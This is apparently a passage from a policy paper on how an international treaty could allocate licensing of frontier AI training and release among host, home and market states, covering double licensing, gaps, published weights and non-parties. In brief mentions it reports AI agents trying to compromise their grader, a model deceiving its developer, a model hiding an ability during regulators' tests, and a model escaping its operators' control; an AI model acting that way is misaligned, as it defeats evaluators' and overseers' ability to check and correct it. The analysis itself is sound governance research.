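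The act's duty to report incidents would also have fit the Hugging Face attack poorly, had it been in force. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The other reportable incidents are harm on the scale that the act defines as catastrophic and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempt to compromise their grader might qualify as this kind of deception, but a developer could argue that it did not.

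A market state could attach conditions to the products it does control. D, for example, might let a company sell its current model only if the company reported on all the models it used internally, including those it never meant to sell. This would work on OpenAI, which has customers nearly everywhere, but not on a laboratory with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, so a market state would have no leverage over it until the model that most worries the state already existed.

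### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market, and it holds the developer responsible even if another company runs the repository. Free and open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, including the duty to appoint a representative, unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above its compute threshold.

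A license from one market state works poorly when a developer publishes a model, because a single upload makes it available in every country. If D refuses a license and the developer obeys, D has in effect decided for the rest of the world. If the developer publishes anyway, a recall order from D would achieve no more than one from the home state.

Meta has tried to exclude the EU from the release of some models. The license terms for the versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 that work with images deny usage rights to people living in the EU and companies based there, although Europeans may still use products that other firms build with the models. These terms give Meta a legal argument that it has not released the models in the EU, but they do not prevent copies from reaching it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a clear exclusion would also shift responsibility to whoever later built such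 a model into a product for the EU. The Commission might then have to deal with a software firm that had no part in training the model and could not explain how it was trained.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameters of its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app also disappeared from Italian app stores. By then Microsoft was offering the model from its own cloud. An Italian authority would have found Microsoft much easier to deal with than DeepSeek. Italy could regulate companies that ran the model on Italian soil, but it could not make the parameters unavailable.

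### When the developer leaves

A developer that dislikes a market state's conditions can withdraw its product or never launch it. Several disputes show how long such an absence may last. They concerned privacy or payments to news publishers rather than catastrophic risk, so they are evidence about companies' commercial behaviour, not about frontier AI licenses.

| Product and market | What happened | Duration |
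|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI blocked Italian users after a privacy order in March 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Google's Bard chatbot in the EU | Google left the EU out of its wide launch in May 2023 while the Irish regulator sought information | 9 weeks |
| DeepSeek's app in South Korea | DeepSeek suspended new downloads during a privacy inquiry in February 2025 | 10 weeks |
| Meta's AI assistant in the EU | Meta postponed the launch in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected to its use of people's posts | 9 months |
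| Google News in Spain | Google closed the service in 2014 over a law that made it pay publishers | 7½ years |
| News on Facebook and Instagram in Canada | Meta blocked news in August 2023 over a similar law | More than 2 years |

In the disputes over their AI products, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all returned within ten weeks. The regulators had asked for things a company could supply, such as clearer notices, a way for people to object, or documents. Google News returned to Spain only after Spain changed its law to let publishers negotiate their own terms. Companies apparently stay away much longer to avoid a permanent cost than a one-time fix. D could therefore expect a short absence if its license required a specific test, and a long one if it required proof of safety that nobody knows how to produce.

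Italy and South Korea are large markets, with more than 50 million people each, and the EU has about 450 million. A country of five million has less to offer a developer, and its experience would be harder to document, because there is no withdrawal to report if a company never launches there. Small states could reduce the risk that developers stay away by accepting one another's licenses. They could also accept a large market's decision but keep a right to object, which would add almost no burden for the developer until a state used it.

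### Release and training

When a developer runs a service on its own servers, the market state is the right authority to license the service's release in its territory. That state can test the finished model and have the service blocked if the developer ignores a refusal, while leaving its neighbours free to decide differently.

Before a developer publishes a model's parameters, a state that can punish the developer afterwards needs to decide whether to allow it. That is usually the developer's home state. A state where the published model is deployed should still be able to license companies that run it for customers there, since those companies often have servers and bank accounts within the state's reach.

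A market state such as D cannot license training itself, because the developer may not have decided whether to sell there when the run begins in B. It can only make its later permission depend on how the training was done. American drug law has a similar rule. A foreign factory may refuse entry to inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration, but the United States then treats its drugs as adulterated and can stop them at the border. D could likewise refuse any model whose developer had not opened its training records to an inspector. A developer that wanted D's customers would then have a strong reason to keep good records. But the refusal would come after the run had finished, when thieves could already have copied the parameters and the developer's own staff might have been using the model for months. A treaty that requires a decision before training starts must therefore assign that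 decision to B or A.

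## Two states requiring a license for one activity

The host state, the home state and the market state each have a reasonable claim to license a developer's work. Unless a treaty assigns licensing to one of them, the developer may face double licensing, where two or more states each require their own license for the same activity.

A developer can hold several licenses without double licensing. In the standard case, B might license the pre-training and C the post-training, so each government decides about a different run on different machines. If A also requires a license for the pre-training in B, two governments decide about the same run, and either can forbid what the other has allowed.

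Whether states B and C are licensing the same activity depends on how the treaty defines an activity. They would be if it treated the development of a model as one activity, but not if it treated each training run and each release as separate activities.

### Counting the licensors

Suppose the treaty recognises all three jurisdictional bases and ranks none of them above the others.

| Activity | Host state | Home state | Market state |
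|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training in B | B | A | None yet |
| Post-training in C | C | A | None yet |
| Sale in D | None | A | D |

The developer needs six licenses from four governments, two for each activity. Suppose the treaty also recognised links to E, where the executives work, and F, the majority shareholder's state, much as the seabed rules require a second sponsor. If E and F each licensed all three activities, the developer would need twelve licenses. Selling the model in forty countries instead of one would raise the total to fifty-one.

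### What a second license costs

Two reviews take little longer than one if they run at the same time, but a regulator may prefer to wait for the other's decision. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries* gives the American government 180 days to decide on a license for a rocket launch. If A and B each took that long over the pre-training, the developer would wait 180 days for parallel reviews and 360 days if B started only when A had finished. At roughly $10 million for each idle month, a developer that had already bought the 15,600 chips would lose about $60 million with parallel reviews and $120 million with consecutive ones.

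Parallel reviews still last as long as the slowest one. If each regulator meets its deadline 80% of the time, and their delays are unrelated, two regulators both finish on time in 64% of cases and four in only 41%. The launch statute provides some protection against delay by requiring the government to tell an applicant about unresolved issues after 120 days, and to notify two congressional committees if it misses the deadline for a decision. An AI treaty could copy both duties, with regulators notifying the other parties to the treaty instead of the committees.

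Differences between licenses usually add to the developer's work without making compliance impossible. If state A requires three safety tests and state B requires the same three plus two more, the developer runs five. Complying with both licenses is impossible only when one state requires what the other forbids. Even two defensible conditions can conflict in this way. For instance, B might require the developer to leave a copy of the finished parameters with its inspectors, while A, worried about theft, forbids any copy outside A.

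The American export order on Claude Fable 5 could have conflicted with another state's license, since the order covered foreign persons, presumably including foreign officials. If the license had required Anthropic to let that state's inspectors test the model, the company could not have obeyed both governments without an exemption. A treaty could require the two regulators to resolve such a conflict within a fixed time and protect the developer from penalties until they did.

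Each additional licensor also learns some of the developer's secrets. Trager and colleagues warn that people who oversee AI companies may pick up algorithms, methods of preparing data, and key hyperparameters, the settings that control training. Someone could also copy a regulator's files on site or steal them in a cyberattack. Trager and colleagues prefer domestic regulators partly to guard against such leaks. Double licensing weakens this safeguard, because a company from A must show officials in B information that it would otherwise show only to its own government. If each government independently had a 5% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10% with two governments and about 19% with four.

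### The case for overlap

A second regulator can catch an unsafe run that the first one missed. Suppose each licensor approves a sound run with probability 0.9 and refuses an unsafe run with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a frontier AI regulator would be right. A run needs every licensor's approval, which gives the following results.

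| Number of licensors | Chance that a sound run wins approval from all | Chance that at least one refuses an unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

The four governments in the standard case would together refuse about a third of sound projects. Most of the safety gained by adding licensors comes from the second. If five of 100 applications are unsafe, a second licensor stops about one more unsafe run and blocks between eight and nine more sound ones. A third licensor blocks about 24 sound runs for each additional unsafe run it stops, and a fourth blocks about 73.

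Accepting eight wrong refusals to get one right one makes sense if the unsafe model could help somebody kill thousands of people, but not if it would only give customers poor advice. A refused developer can usually change its plans and apply again, while nobody can undo a catastrophe. This suggests requiring a second approval only for the runs that worry states most, such as those above 10²⁷ FLOP, and leaving the rest to one licensor.

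### Regulators who share evaluators

The table overstates the benefit if the licensors make the same mistakes. Suppose A and B both hire the same organisation to test a checkpoint and follow its advice. They refuse an unsafe run with probability 0.7, the same as either would alone. They approve a sound run with probability 0.9, so the developer loses less than it would under independent reviews, but it must still file two applications and trust two governments with its secrets. If they shared an evaluator for half of all applications and worked independently on the other half, they would stop an unsafe run with probability 0.81.

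The two states are likely to share tests because, as Trager and colleagues point out, the expertise needed to write technical standards for AI is concentrated in a few private organisations. Small states would have few other places to buy tests. The developer would probably send both regulators the same documents, and a model that hid an ability during one government's test might well hide it during the other's.

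Each regulator may also review less carefully because it knows about the other. If this lowered each one's chance of refusing an unsafe run from 0.7 to 0.45, the chance that at least one refused would be about 0.70, and the second license would have added nothing.

The International Electrotechnical Commission runs certification schemes for electrical equipment. According to Trager and colleagues, it forbids participating jurisdictions to repeat tests, so that none of them can make the process more onerous or more political. A similar rule for AI would save months, but both states' licensing decisions would then depend on one set of results.

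Requiring two licenses is more useful if the two states examine different evidence, such as the machines' logs in B and the company's staff and accounts in A, because their mistakes would then be largely independent. A treaty meant to ensure two checks on a large training run could therefore have B verify the hardware and A judge the safety case, which takes less work than having both do everything.

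### Two signatures in the superintelligence draft

Scher and colleagues deliberately require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a monitored run. Before the inspectors decide, the government responsible for the run must report it to the treaty's technical body and give the body's staff access to all the training code and data. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors may require changes. The technical body can also refuse a run if it does not get enough access to the data, and can order a pause if later monitoring shows worrying behaviour.

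This requirement does not depend on the usual bases of jurisdiction. If a Brazilian company planned a run of 5×10²³ FLOP in Brazil for Brazilian customers, the United States and China would both have to sign, though neither would be the host, home or market state. Brazil would have consented to their authority when it joined the treaty.

Under the draft, the United States and China verify in parallel because neither would rely on the other's word. According to its notes, this gives each party the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. Each country's inspector is there to make sure the other country does not cheat. The two inspectors' errors would probably be more independent than those of two friendly regulators, since rivals have good reason to do their own tests.

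Rivalry also gives an inspector a motive to refuse a sound run. Article IV of the draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer and does not limit the grounds for refusal. If suspicion reduced each side's rate of approving sound runs to 60%, and the two sides decided independently, both would approve only 36% of them. Scher and colleagues can accept such a low approval rate more easily than most drafters could, because they want frontier development to stop.

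Requiring both signatures exposes secrets, because the technical body shares information about declared runs with both governments. The draft requires supervised access, logs of who has seen the data, and protection against copying. Inspectors may not carry storage devices or data out of the building. These rules protect files better than ideas, since an inspector who has understood a new training method will remember it.

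### Rules that choose one licensor

States that want to avoid overlap need a rule to decide which of them issues the license. The table shows how four such rules apply to the standard case. Its first column describes how the parties in this example have used each rule.

| Allocation rule | Pre-training in B | Post-training in C | Sale in D | Licenses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | A and C | A and D | 6 |
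| Order of priority, with the host state first for training and the market state first for sales | B | C | D | 3 |
| Agreement between states, where A has left training in B to B and has no agreement with C or D | B | A and C | A and D | 5 |
| Transfer of duties, where A starts with every duty and transfers the pre-training to B | B | A | A | 3 |
| One regulator for a bloc, where B, C and D are members and A is not | A and the bloc | A and the bloc | A and the bloc | 6, from two regulators |

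### An order of priority for waste at sea

A ship may load waste in one state, fly the flag of another and dump the waste in the ocean. Under Article 9 of the London Protocol of 1996, the state where the ship loads the waste issues the permit, which the protocol defines as permission granted in advance (IEA Database Project, *London Dumping Protocol*, 1996). The flag state issues it only if the ship loads the waste in a state that has not joined the protocol. At most one party therefore has the duty to issue the permit for a given cargo.

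Loading is a sensible time to decide whether to license dumping because it comes before the dumping, port officials can take samples, and nobody is likely to dispute where the ship was. The place of a training run has the same advantages, whereas a company's nationality can depend on which of three tests a state applies.

Under the protocol, one state issues the permit, but three may have a duty to act against a ship that breaks its terms. Article 10 requires each party to apply the rules to ships that fly its flag, ships that load in its territory, and ships it believes are dumping in areas under its jurisdiction. An AI treaty could similarly let B alone decide whether the pre-training went ahead, but require A to penalise the developer for violating B's conditions. This would help if the developer had no assets in B.

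The state that issues a dumping permit may add its own criteria to the protocol's, so it can still be strict under the rule. Sometimes a second government must also approve, because the Law of the Sea Convention separately requires the coastal state's approval before anyone dumps waste in its territorial sea or exclusive economic zone, or on its continental shelf. A state that receives the waste therefore still has a say, as D would over a model that the developer wanted to sell there.

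Unlike a shipload, which usually comes from one port, a model may come from two host states, so B and C would still have to count compute for the whole model.

### Agreement between states about rocket launches

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define "appropriate". If a company from state X launches from state Y, both states can plausibly claim to be the appropriate one, or each can claim that the other is.

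American law regulates space launches based on where they take place and the nationality of who conducts them, and agreements with other governments can adjust its reach. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2019) counts a company as an American citizen if it exists under American law, or if it is foreign but Americans hold the controlling interest. The launch statute treats these two kinds of company differently.

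| Company | Launch in the United States | Launch outside any country, such as from the high seas | Launch in a foreign country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed under American law | License | License | License |
| Foreign, under American control | License | License, unless an agreement gives a foreign government jurisdiction | No license, unless an agreement gives the United States jurisdiction |
| Foreign, under foreign control | License | No license | No license |

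Under these exceptions, an agreement can remove the American license requirement only for a foreign company under American control that launches outside any country's territory. A company formed in Delaware needs an American license wherever it launches, even if the host country has also licensed the launch. Another section of the U.S. Code requires the government to carry out the launch law consistently with its treaties, so a treaty might be able to allocate licensing authority in more cases than the exceptions cover.

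Two states therefore sometimes license the same activity. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, acknowledges "the possibility of dual licensing requirements" in *International Affairs*. Rocket Lab, an American company that launches from New Zealand through a subsidiary, is subject to both countries' regimes, according to *International regulatory cooperation on space activities* from New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE. New Zealand's law lets a foreign authorisation meet some requirements at least in part, according to MBIE's *Outer space and high-altitude activities regulatory system*.

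Rocket Lab has nevertheless launched dozens of rockets from New Zealand, which is good evidence that two licenses need not stop an industry. The two regulators signed a memorandum of cooperation in 2018 and replaced it in 2024, after American regulations changed. The current FAA text begins with the aim of a shared understanding of the American licensing system. The FAA lists memoranda or declarations with ten governments, the latest with Japan in August 2026. But Rocket Lab flies the same type of rocket repeatedly, so officials in both countries know it well. Each frontier training run is larger than the last or different from it, so the second license might not become routine in the same way.

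An AI treaty that relied on agreements between pairs of states could need up to 780 of them for forty parties. Most pairs would never share a training run, but the standard case alone involves three pairs (A and B, A and C, and A and D). The treaty would also need a rule for when two states have no agreement. Requiring both to license would burden the developer with duplicate licensing because the states failed to negotiate, while requiring neither to license would expose the public to an activity that may be unlicensed.

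### Transferring duties over a leased aircraft

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, the state where an aircraft is registered must certify that it is fit to fly and license its crew. This works badly for leased aircraft, because an airliner registered in Ireland may fly for an Indonesian airline for years, far from any Irish inspector. The aviation journalist Learmount reported that the problem had been described as a "regulatory nightmare".

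Article 83 bis, an amendment, lets the state of registry transfer some or all of these duties, by agreement, to the state where the airline has its main place of business. The state of registry is then no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred. Other parties to the amendment must respect the arrangement once the two governments have either registered it with the UN's aviation agency and published it, or notified those parties directly.

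An order of priority depends on facts that the governments cannot change, but a transfer lets them correct a result that makes no sense. The earlier variation of the standard case, in which the company is registered in A but its executives and researchers are in E, is close to the leased airliner. If the treaty made A the licensor because the company is registered there, A could transfer the whole job to E. A could also transfer only part of it, by asking B to inspect the data center while A kept the decision on the license.

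Without limits, a home state could transfer licensing duties for its developers to a friendly or careless state. Aviation rules limit this by allowing transfers only to the operator's state. An AI treaty could likewise allow transfers only to states that host the training run or the developer's main laboratories, and require the home state to take the duty back if the other state stopped performing it.

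Governments would also struggle to negotiate a separate transfer for each training run, because the pre-training in B lasts only ninety days, while an aircraft lease may last for years. They would need standing agreements that applied whenever a developer from A rented machines in B. The history of Article 83 bis is also a reason to put an allocation rule in the original treaty. States adopted the amendment in 1980, but it took effect only in 1997, after 98 ratifications, and it binds only the states that have ratified it.

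### One regulator for a bloc

The EU has removed double licensing among its members for one set of rules, the duties of general-purpose model developers. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities still supervise most other AI systems. They can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but France and Germany, for example, cannot demand different sets of safety documents under these rules.

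These duties are not licenses, but if they were, a single regulator for the bloc would spare developers from needing 27 separate approvals. If 27 governments decided independently and each had a 90% chance of approving a sound model, the chance that all of them approved it would be 6%, compared with 90% for a single regulator. One government's refusal would keep a paid service out of that country only, but it would block the release of a model whose parameters are published.

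A bloc regulator also has more information than separate host states. If B, C and D were all members, it could add up the compute from both training runs without asking anyone for figures, and would already know the model when the developer applied to sell it. The AI Office does not have that role today, because its powers depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market. It would need new powers to decide whether a training run in Finland may start.

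If a bloc's single regulator wrongly approved a model, the mistake would apply across the whole bloc, and no member state would have a separate license to refuse. EU members accept this risk partly because they write the bloc's laws together and can challenge the Commission in a common court. States without such institutions would find it much harder to give up the decision. A bloc's license also doesn't replace those of states outside it, so in the standard case A would still require its own licenses.

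### Separate licenses for separate things

A treaty can also reduce double licensing by having each license cover something different. Trager and colleagues propose one license for developing and deploying a frontier model, another for the company that trains it, and another for the data center. They give no rule for a model whose developer, machines and customers are in different countries, but some states are better placed than others to issue each license.

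| License | What the applicant must show or do | State that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Secure systems, a record of compliance, and adherence to guidance on sharing models | Home state, by the seat test |
| Data center | An account of its chips, strong cybersecurity, and refusal of unlicensed companies and projects | Host state |
| Model, for training | A description of the training procedure, the data and the hardware, with an evaluation of the risks | Host state or home state, but the treaty must choose one |
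| Model, for release | Controls on access, further training and copying | Market state for a service, home state for published parameters |

The last two rows split what Trager and colleagues treat as a single license, because training and release happen at different times and often in different countries.

In the standard case, A would license the company, B and C would license the data centers in their territory, and D would license the sale. If the treaty also gave A the training decisions, the developer would deal with two governments, A and D, while the cloud companies dealt with B and C. Nobody would need two licenses for the same activity. Most of the delay would also disappear, because the company and the data centers would already be licensed and each new run would need only a new training license.

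The division also limits the spread of secrets. Officials in B would see how many chips the developer used and how the operator protected them, but would not need the training data. Officials in A would need it, but they already supervise the company.

Conditions can still overlap where two licenses protect the same thing. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, the company must have secure systems, and the data center must protect frontier models from attack. During pre-training in B, both duties cover the same parameter file. If A ordered the developer to encrypt the file with keys that only the developer's staff held, and B ordered the operator to keep a key for emergencies, the conditions would again contradict each other. The treaty would do better to let B regulate access to the building and its network, and let A regulate who may hold the keys.

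## Activities that no state licenses

A licensing gap is an activity that the drafters meant the treaty to cover but that no state has a duty to license. Two licenses for one run delay a developer and add expense, but a gap can let a company train or release a dangerous model that no government has reviewed. Training a weather model above the compute threshold is not a gap if the drafters never meant to cover weather models. A run that a state had a duty to license but ignored is not a gap either, because that state is in breach. A gap is a fault in the treaty's text, since it exists even when every government has kept its promises.

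### How gaps arise

A trigger leaves a gap when it misses a model the drafters were worried about. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was close to the best models of its time but below the thresholds in every enacted frontier law. If the drafters of a treaty wanted to cover such models but set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, no party would have had to license R1. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered it and many others, since Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above that figure in mid-2025.

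A different gap arises when a treaty does not clearly assign the license to one state, because each state may leave it to the other. If the treaty only requires each party to license "frontier training under its jurisdiction", state A may pass a statute that covers data centers in A, and state B one that covers companies registered in B. A developer from A that rents chips in B then needs no license, and each government can defend its statute as a fair reading of the treaty. A training run at Stargate UAE could already go unlicensed by both the US and the UAE in a similar way.

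Some activities take place in states that never joined a licensing treaty. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights contains no licensing duty, but it gives an idea of which states those might be. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income members of the OECD. None came from Africa, or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. A licensing treaty with the same membership would not include China, India or the United Arab Emirates, so no party would host a frontier run at Stargate UAE.

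### The military exemption

A treaty can also include a deliberate gap, such as the exemption for military and intelligence systems that Trager and colleagues propose. They defend the exemption by arguing that private companies build most of the leading models. They cite figures showing that in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also think states could regulate civilian AI fairly soon, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. They hope monitoring methods developed for civilian models will later help with military ones.

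Suppose state A's defence ministry trains a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP in its own data center. The ministry needs no license from any state, though a company doing the same work on the same chips would need one. The exemption may be necessary to get military powers to join, but it does not make the ministry's model any safer than a company's. Thieves could steal it, or it could escape its operators' control.

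The definition also leaves hard cases. A company might train a model under a defence contract while its own staff make the technical decisions, and it is unclear whether that work is under the "direct authority" of the state, as the exemption requires. A ministry might also later give a military model to a hospital or a software firm. The treaty could end the exemption as soon as anyone outside the armed forces or intelligence services is to receive the model, and require a license before the handover. The original training run would still go unreviewed, but the exemption would not cover civilian use.

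The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers military data centers but allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They concede that different rules for different sites might look unfair and make the agreement harder to sustain. A licensing treaty could require less by having each party license its military runs through its own cleared officials and tell the others only how many licenses it had issued, a number they would have to take on trust.

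### Five cases under four rules

The next test assumes a treaty with forty parties, not including N. Each party requires a license above 10²⁶ FLOP and counts all the compute that goes into a model. Under the priority order, the host state licenses the model if it is a party. If it is not, the duty passes to the home state, much as it passes to the flag state under the London Protocol. If the home state is not a party either, the duty passes to the market state.

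The table shows how many parties must issue a license for the model.

| Case | Host-state rule | Home-state rule | Market-state rule | Host, then home, then market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard case, with A, B, C and D all parties | 2 (B and C) | 1 (A) | 1 (D) | 2 (B and C) |
| A developer from A trains in N and has not yet offered the model | 0 | 1 (A) | 0 | 1 (A) |
| A developer from N trains in B and has not yet offered the model | 1 (B) | 0 | 0 | 1 (B) |
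| A developer from N trains in N and sells in D | 0 | 0 | 1 (D) | 1 (D) |
| A developer from N trains in N and publishes the weights | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The host-state rule gives a zero only for training in N, which has not promised to license anything. The home-state rule gives a zero only for developers that belong to N. The market-state rule gives a zero when nobody is selling the model yet. It would give a one after the first sale in a party, but by then the training is over.

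Combining two of the links still leaves a gap. If only the host and home states issue licenses, no state licenses a developer from N that trains in N. If only the host and market states do, the developer from A is unlicensed until it starts selling. If only the home and market states do, the developer from N that trains in B is unlicensed. Every case in the table has a licensor only when all three links are used, as they are in the priority order, which therefore has no zeros.

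The standard case requires two licenses because B and C each license their own run, so no run is licensed twice. Other cases require forty because one upload offers a model in every country. The forty requirements give the parties little control, since the developer can upload from N without applying to any party. The priority order should name a single state for these cases, perhaps the one where the developer earns the most, so that at least one authority can examine the model and advise the rest.

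The license for the sale in D also leaves the training in N unreviewed. If the developer from N trains at home and uses the model only internally, every column shows zero because no party has a link to the activity. Rules that divide duties among the parties cannot close that gap.

### "Jurisdiction or control"

States could close the other gaps by widening their duty to cover activities outside their territory. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a party must prevent the development of such weapons on its territory and "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide to the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes a similar duty to regulate toxic chemicals. Scher and colleagues use a narrower phrase for training runs, "any entity within its jurisdiction", which omits control.

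The words "jurisdiction" and "control" cover different cases. A state has jurisdiction over a ship that flies its flag, even on the high seas, and over a satellite on its register, so the phrase would cover a data center on either, outside any state's territory. A state may control a military base abroad without owning the land, so the phrase would also cover chips there.

It would probably not cover an ordinary commercial data center in N that belongs to a cloud company from A. In these treaties, control normally means control by the state itself, not ownership by one of its companies. Drafters who want to include that data center should require each party to license large runs on machines that its companies own or operate, wherever the machines are.

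The phrase "jurisdiction or control" closes gaps but brings back double licensing, since A and B could both claim authority over a run by A's developer in B. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts legal rules for states to consider, faced the same problem in its articles on cross-border harm, and wrote in its commentary that territory prevails when two states' claims compete. An AI treaty could do the same by giving the primary duty to the party with the run "on its territory" and using "jurisdiction or control" only for runs that no party hosts.

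The treaty's wording also has no effect until a legislature acts on it. According to OPCW (2024), the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, 153 parties (79%) had fully enacted the ban on chemical weapons, but only 131 (68%) had fully extended their laws to cover conduct abroad, 27 years after the convention took effect. If an AI treaty relied on home states to cover training in N, many of them may well be slower to enact that part than the rest.

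### A licensor of last resort

A treaty can name a state or body that must act when no other is required to. The priority order does this when the host has not joined the treaty, but not when the host has joined and has no working regulator. If B is such a host, its failure to act is a breach, but the developer and the public still have no licensing decision. The treaty could pass the duty to A if B has not opened a review within, say, sixty days.

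If A then took 180 days, the developer in the standard case would wait 240 days in all and lose about $80 million on idle chips. B might also start leaving difficult applications to other states while keeping the investment, so the treaty would need to penalize hosts that did this often, for example by making them pay for A's review.

A's greater weakness is that it cannot inspect the machines. For a run in N, A could refuse the license unless N let inspectors in. N would have some reason to agree, since it would otherwise lose the customer.

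When the developer has no clear home state, the default licensor would have to be an international body. Scher and colleagues come close to this by requiring American and Chinese signatures, so that among the parties no activity above 10²² FLOP lacks a licensor. Few governments would accept such an arrangement for ordinary licensing, but more might accept a small treaty office that dealt only with cases no state licenses.

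The last-resort licensor needs to know when no state has ruled on a run. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that existing surveys of AI rules do not record when a state is confirmed to have no rule, so a state that considered a duty and rejected it looks the same as one that nobody has examined. A treaty register should therefore list both licenses and rulings that a run needs no license. If a declared run had neither, the last-resort licensor would know to act.

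### Data center operators

The duty to refuse unlicensed projects, which Trager and colleagues would place on data centers above about 1,000 chips, can also help close licensing gaps. It moves the check to a company that is easy to find and could lose its own license for a violation. In the third case in the table, the operator in B must ask the developer from N for a license before any computation starts. The duty could also cover data centers in N if it applied to operators from A wherever they run data centers.

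The size limit has to match the license threshold. At half of an H100's peak speed, 999 chips perform about 4.3×10²² operations a day, so they would take more than six years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but less than eight months to reach 10²⁵. A limit of 1,000 chips therefore suits a license threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but is too high for one of 10²⁵. Trager and colleagues suggest that a limit on total computing speed may work better than a count of chips, and it would not need revision each time chips got faster. They also suggest that regulators consider the distance between chips and the speed of their connections, because one project might use several data centers.

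Some developers own their data centers. Requiring them to refuse their own unlicensed projects adds nothing to requiring them to get a license, so the state needs its own inspectors or meter readings at those sites.

The duty to refuse also depends on someone being able to grant the license. If the operator in B must refuse every unlicensed run, and A and B each believe the other is responsible for licensing, the developer cannot train at all. The result is a ban that no government decided on and that the developer cannot appeal to anyone. Operators should have this duty only under a treaty that also names a licensor of last resort.

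### Making unlicensed training illegal

In most legal systems, a company may do whatever the law does not forbid, so a training run that no state requires a license for is lawful. The treaty could reverse this by making every party prohibit training above the threshold unless some party has licensed it. Companies would then have a reason to point out gaps in the licensing rules, because they could not start the affected runs until the parties closed the gaps.

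One precedent is Article 9 of an early International Law Commission draft, which would have required states to ensure that nobody carried out certain risky activities under their jurisdiction or control without prior authorization. The Commission's final text, *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), kept an authorization requirement and declares that a state's freedom to permit such activities "is not unlimited", but states have not made it into a treaty. The articles also concern harm through an activity's physical consequences, which fits a leak from a chemical plant much better than a cyberattack with a copied model.

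Scher and colleagues go further in Article II of their draft, which requires the parties to assume that any AI development that breaks the limits without authorization aims at superintelligence. The parties then do not need to prove what a secretive developer intended, but the rule could be harsh. A university that underestimated its compute and passed 10²⁴ FLOP would be treated as trying to build superintelligence, with no chance under the article to show otherwise. A licensing treaty could use a weaker presumption, under which an unlicensed run is illegal but the developer can avoid the heaviest penalties by proving an honest mistake.

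However strict, a prohibition binds only people whom some party's law can reach. The developer from N that trains in N can ignore it.

### Chips, trade and non-parties

States may have ordinary reasons to stay outside a treaty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for governments, notes that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with rules, and can require long negotiations among countries with different goals. A government that stays out for such reasons may still regulate its developers well.

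Scher and colleagues base their rules on whether a state is a party to the treaty. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties presumptively may not sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-parties, and sales of other advanced chips need authorization. Non-parties can still rent AI chips in a party's data centers, where the treaty's inspectors monitor the use. In the table, a developer that cannot get chips in N has to train in a party such as B, so it moves from a case with no host-state license to one in which B must decide whether to issue a license.

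If that fails, the draft allows sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it allows cyber operations, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The drafters think this is necessary because one exception would be enough for a catastrophe. They credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel developed nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea withdrew.

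The legal case for using force is weak. Parties can promise one another not to treat a strike under the treaty as aggression, but N has made no such promise and keeps its protection under the UN Charter. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, and many governments would deny that a training run comes close to an armed attack. Force would also be grossly disproportionate in a treaty that expects to approve most runs.

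Trager and colleagues would certify states based on how well they regulate, and their restrictions on AI imports and chip sales would apply to uncertified states. A government that dislikes treaties could therefore avoid the restrictions by adopting and enforcing the common standards. This is fairer than judging states by treaty membership, and it lets N help close the gap itself.

Trager and colleagues admit that the import rule is hard to apply to software. The rule might stop a company from selling a subscription to N's model in D, but it would be much harder to find out whether a furniture factory in a third country used that model to plan its production. If a firm in D downloaded N's published weights, customs would have no shipment to stop. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a large market gave up its certification, others might drop their restrictions too.

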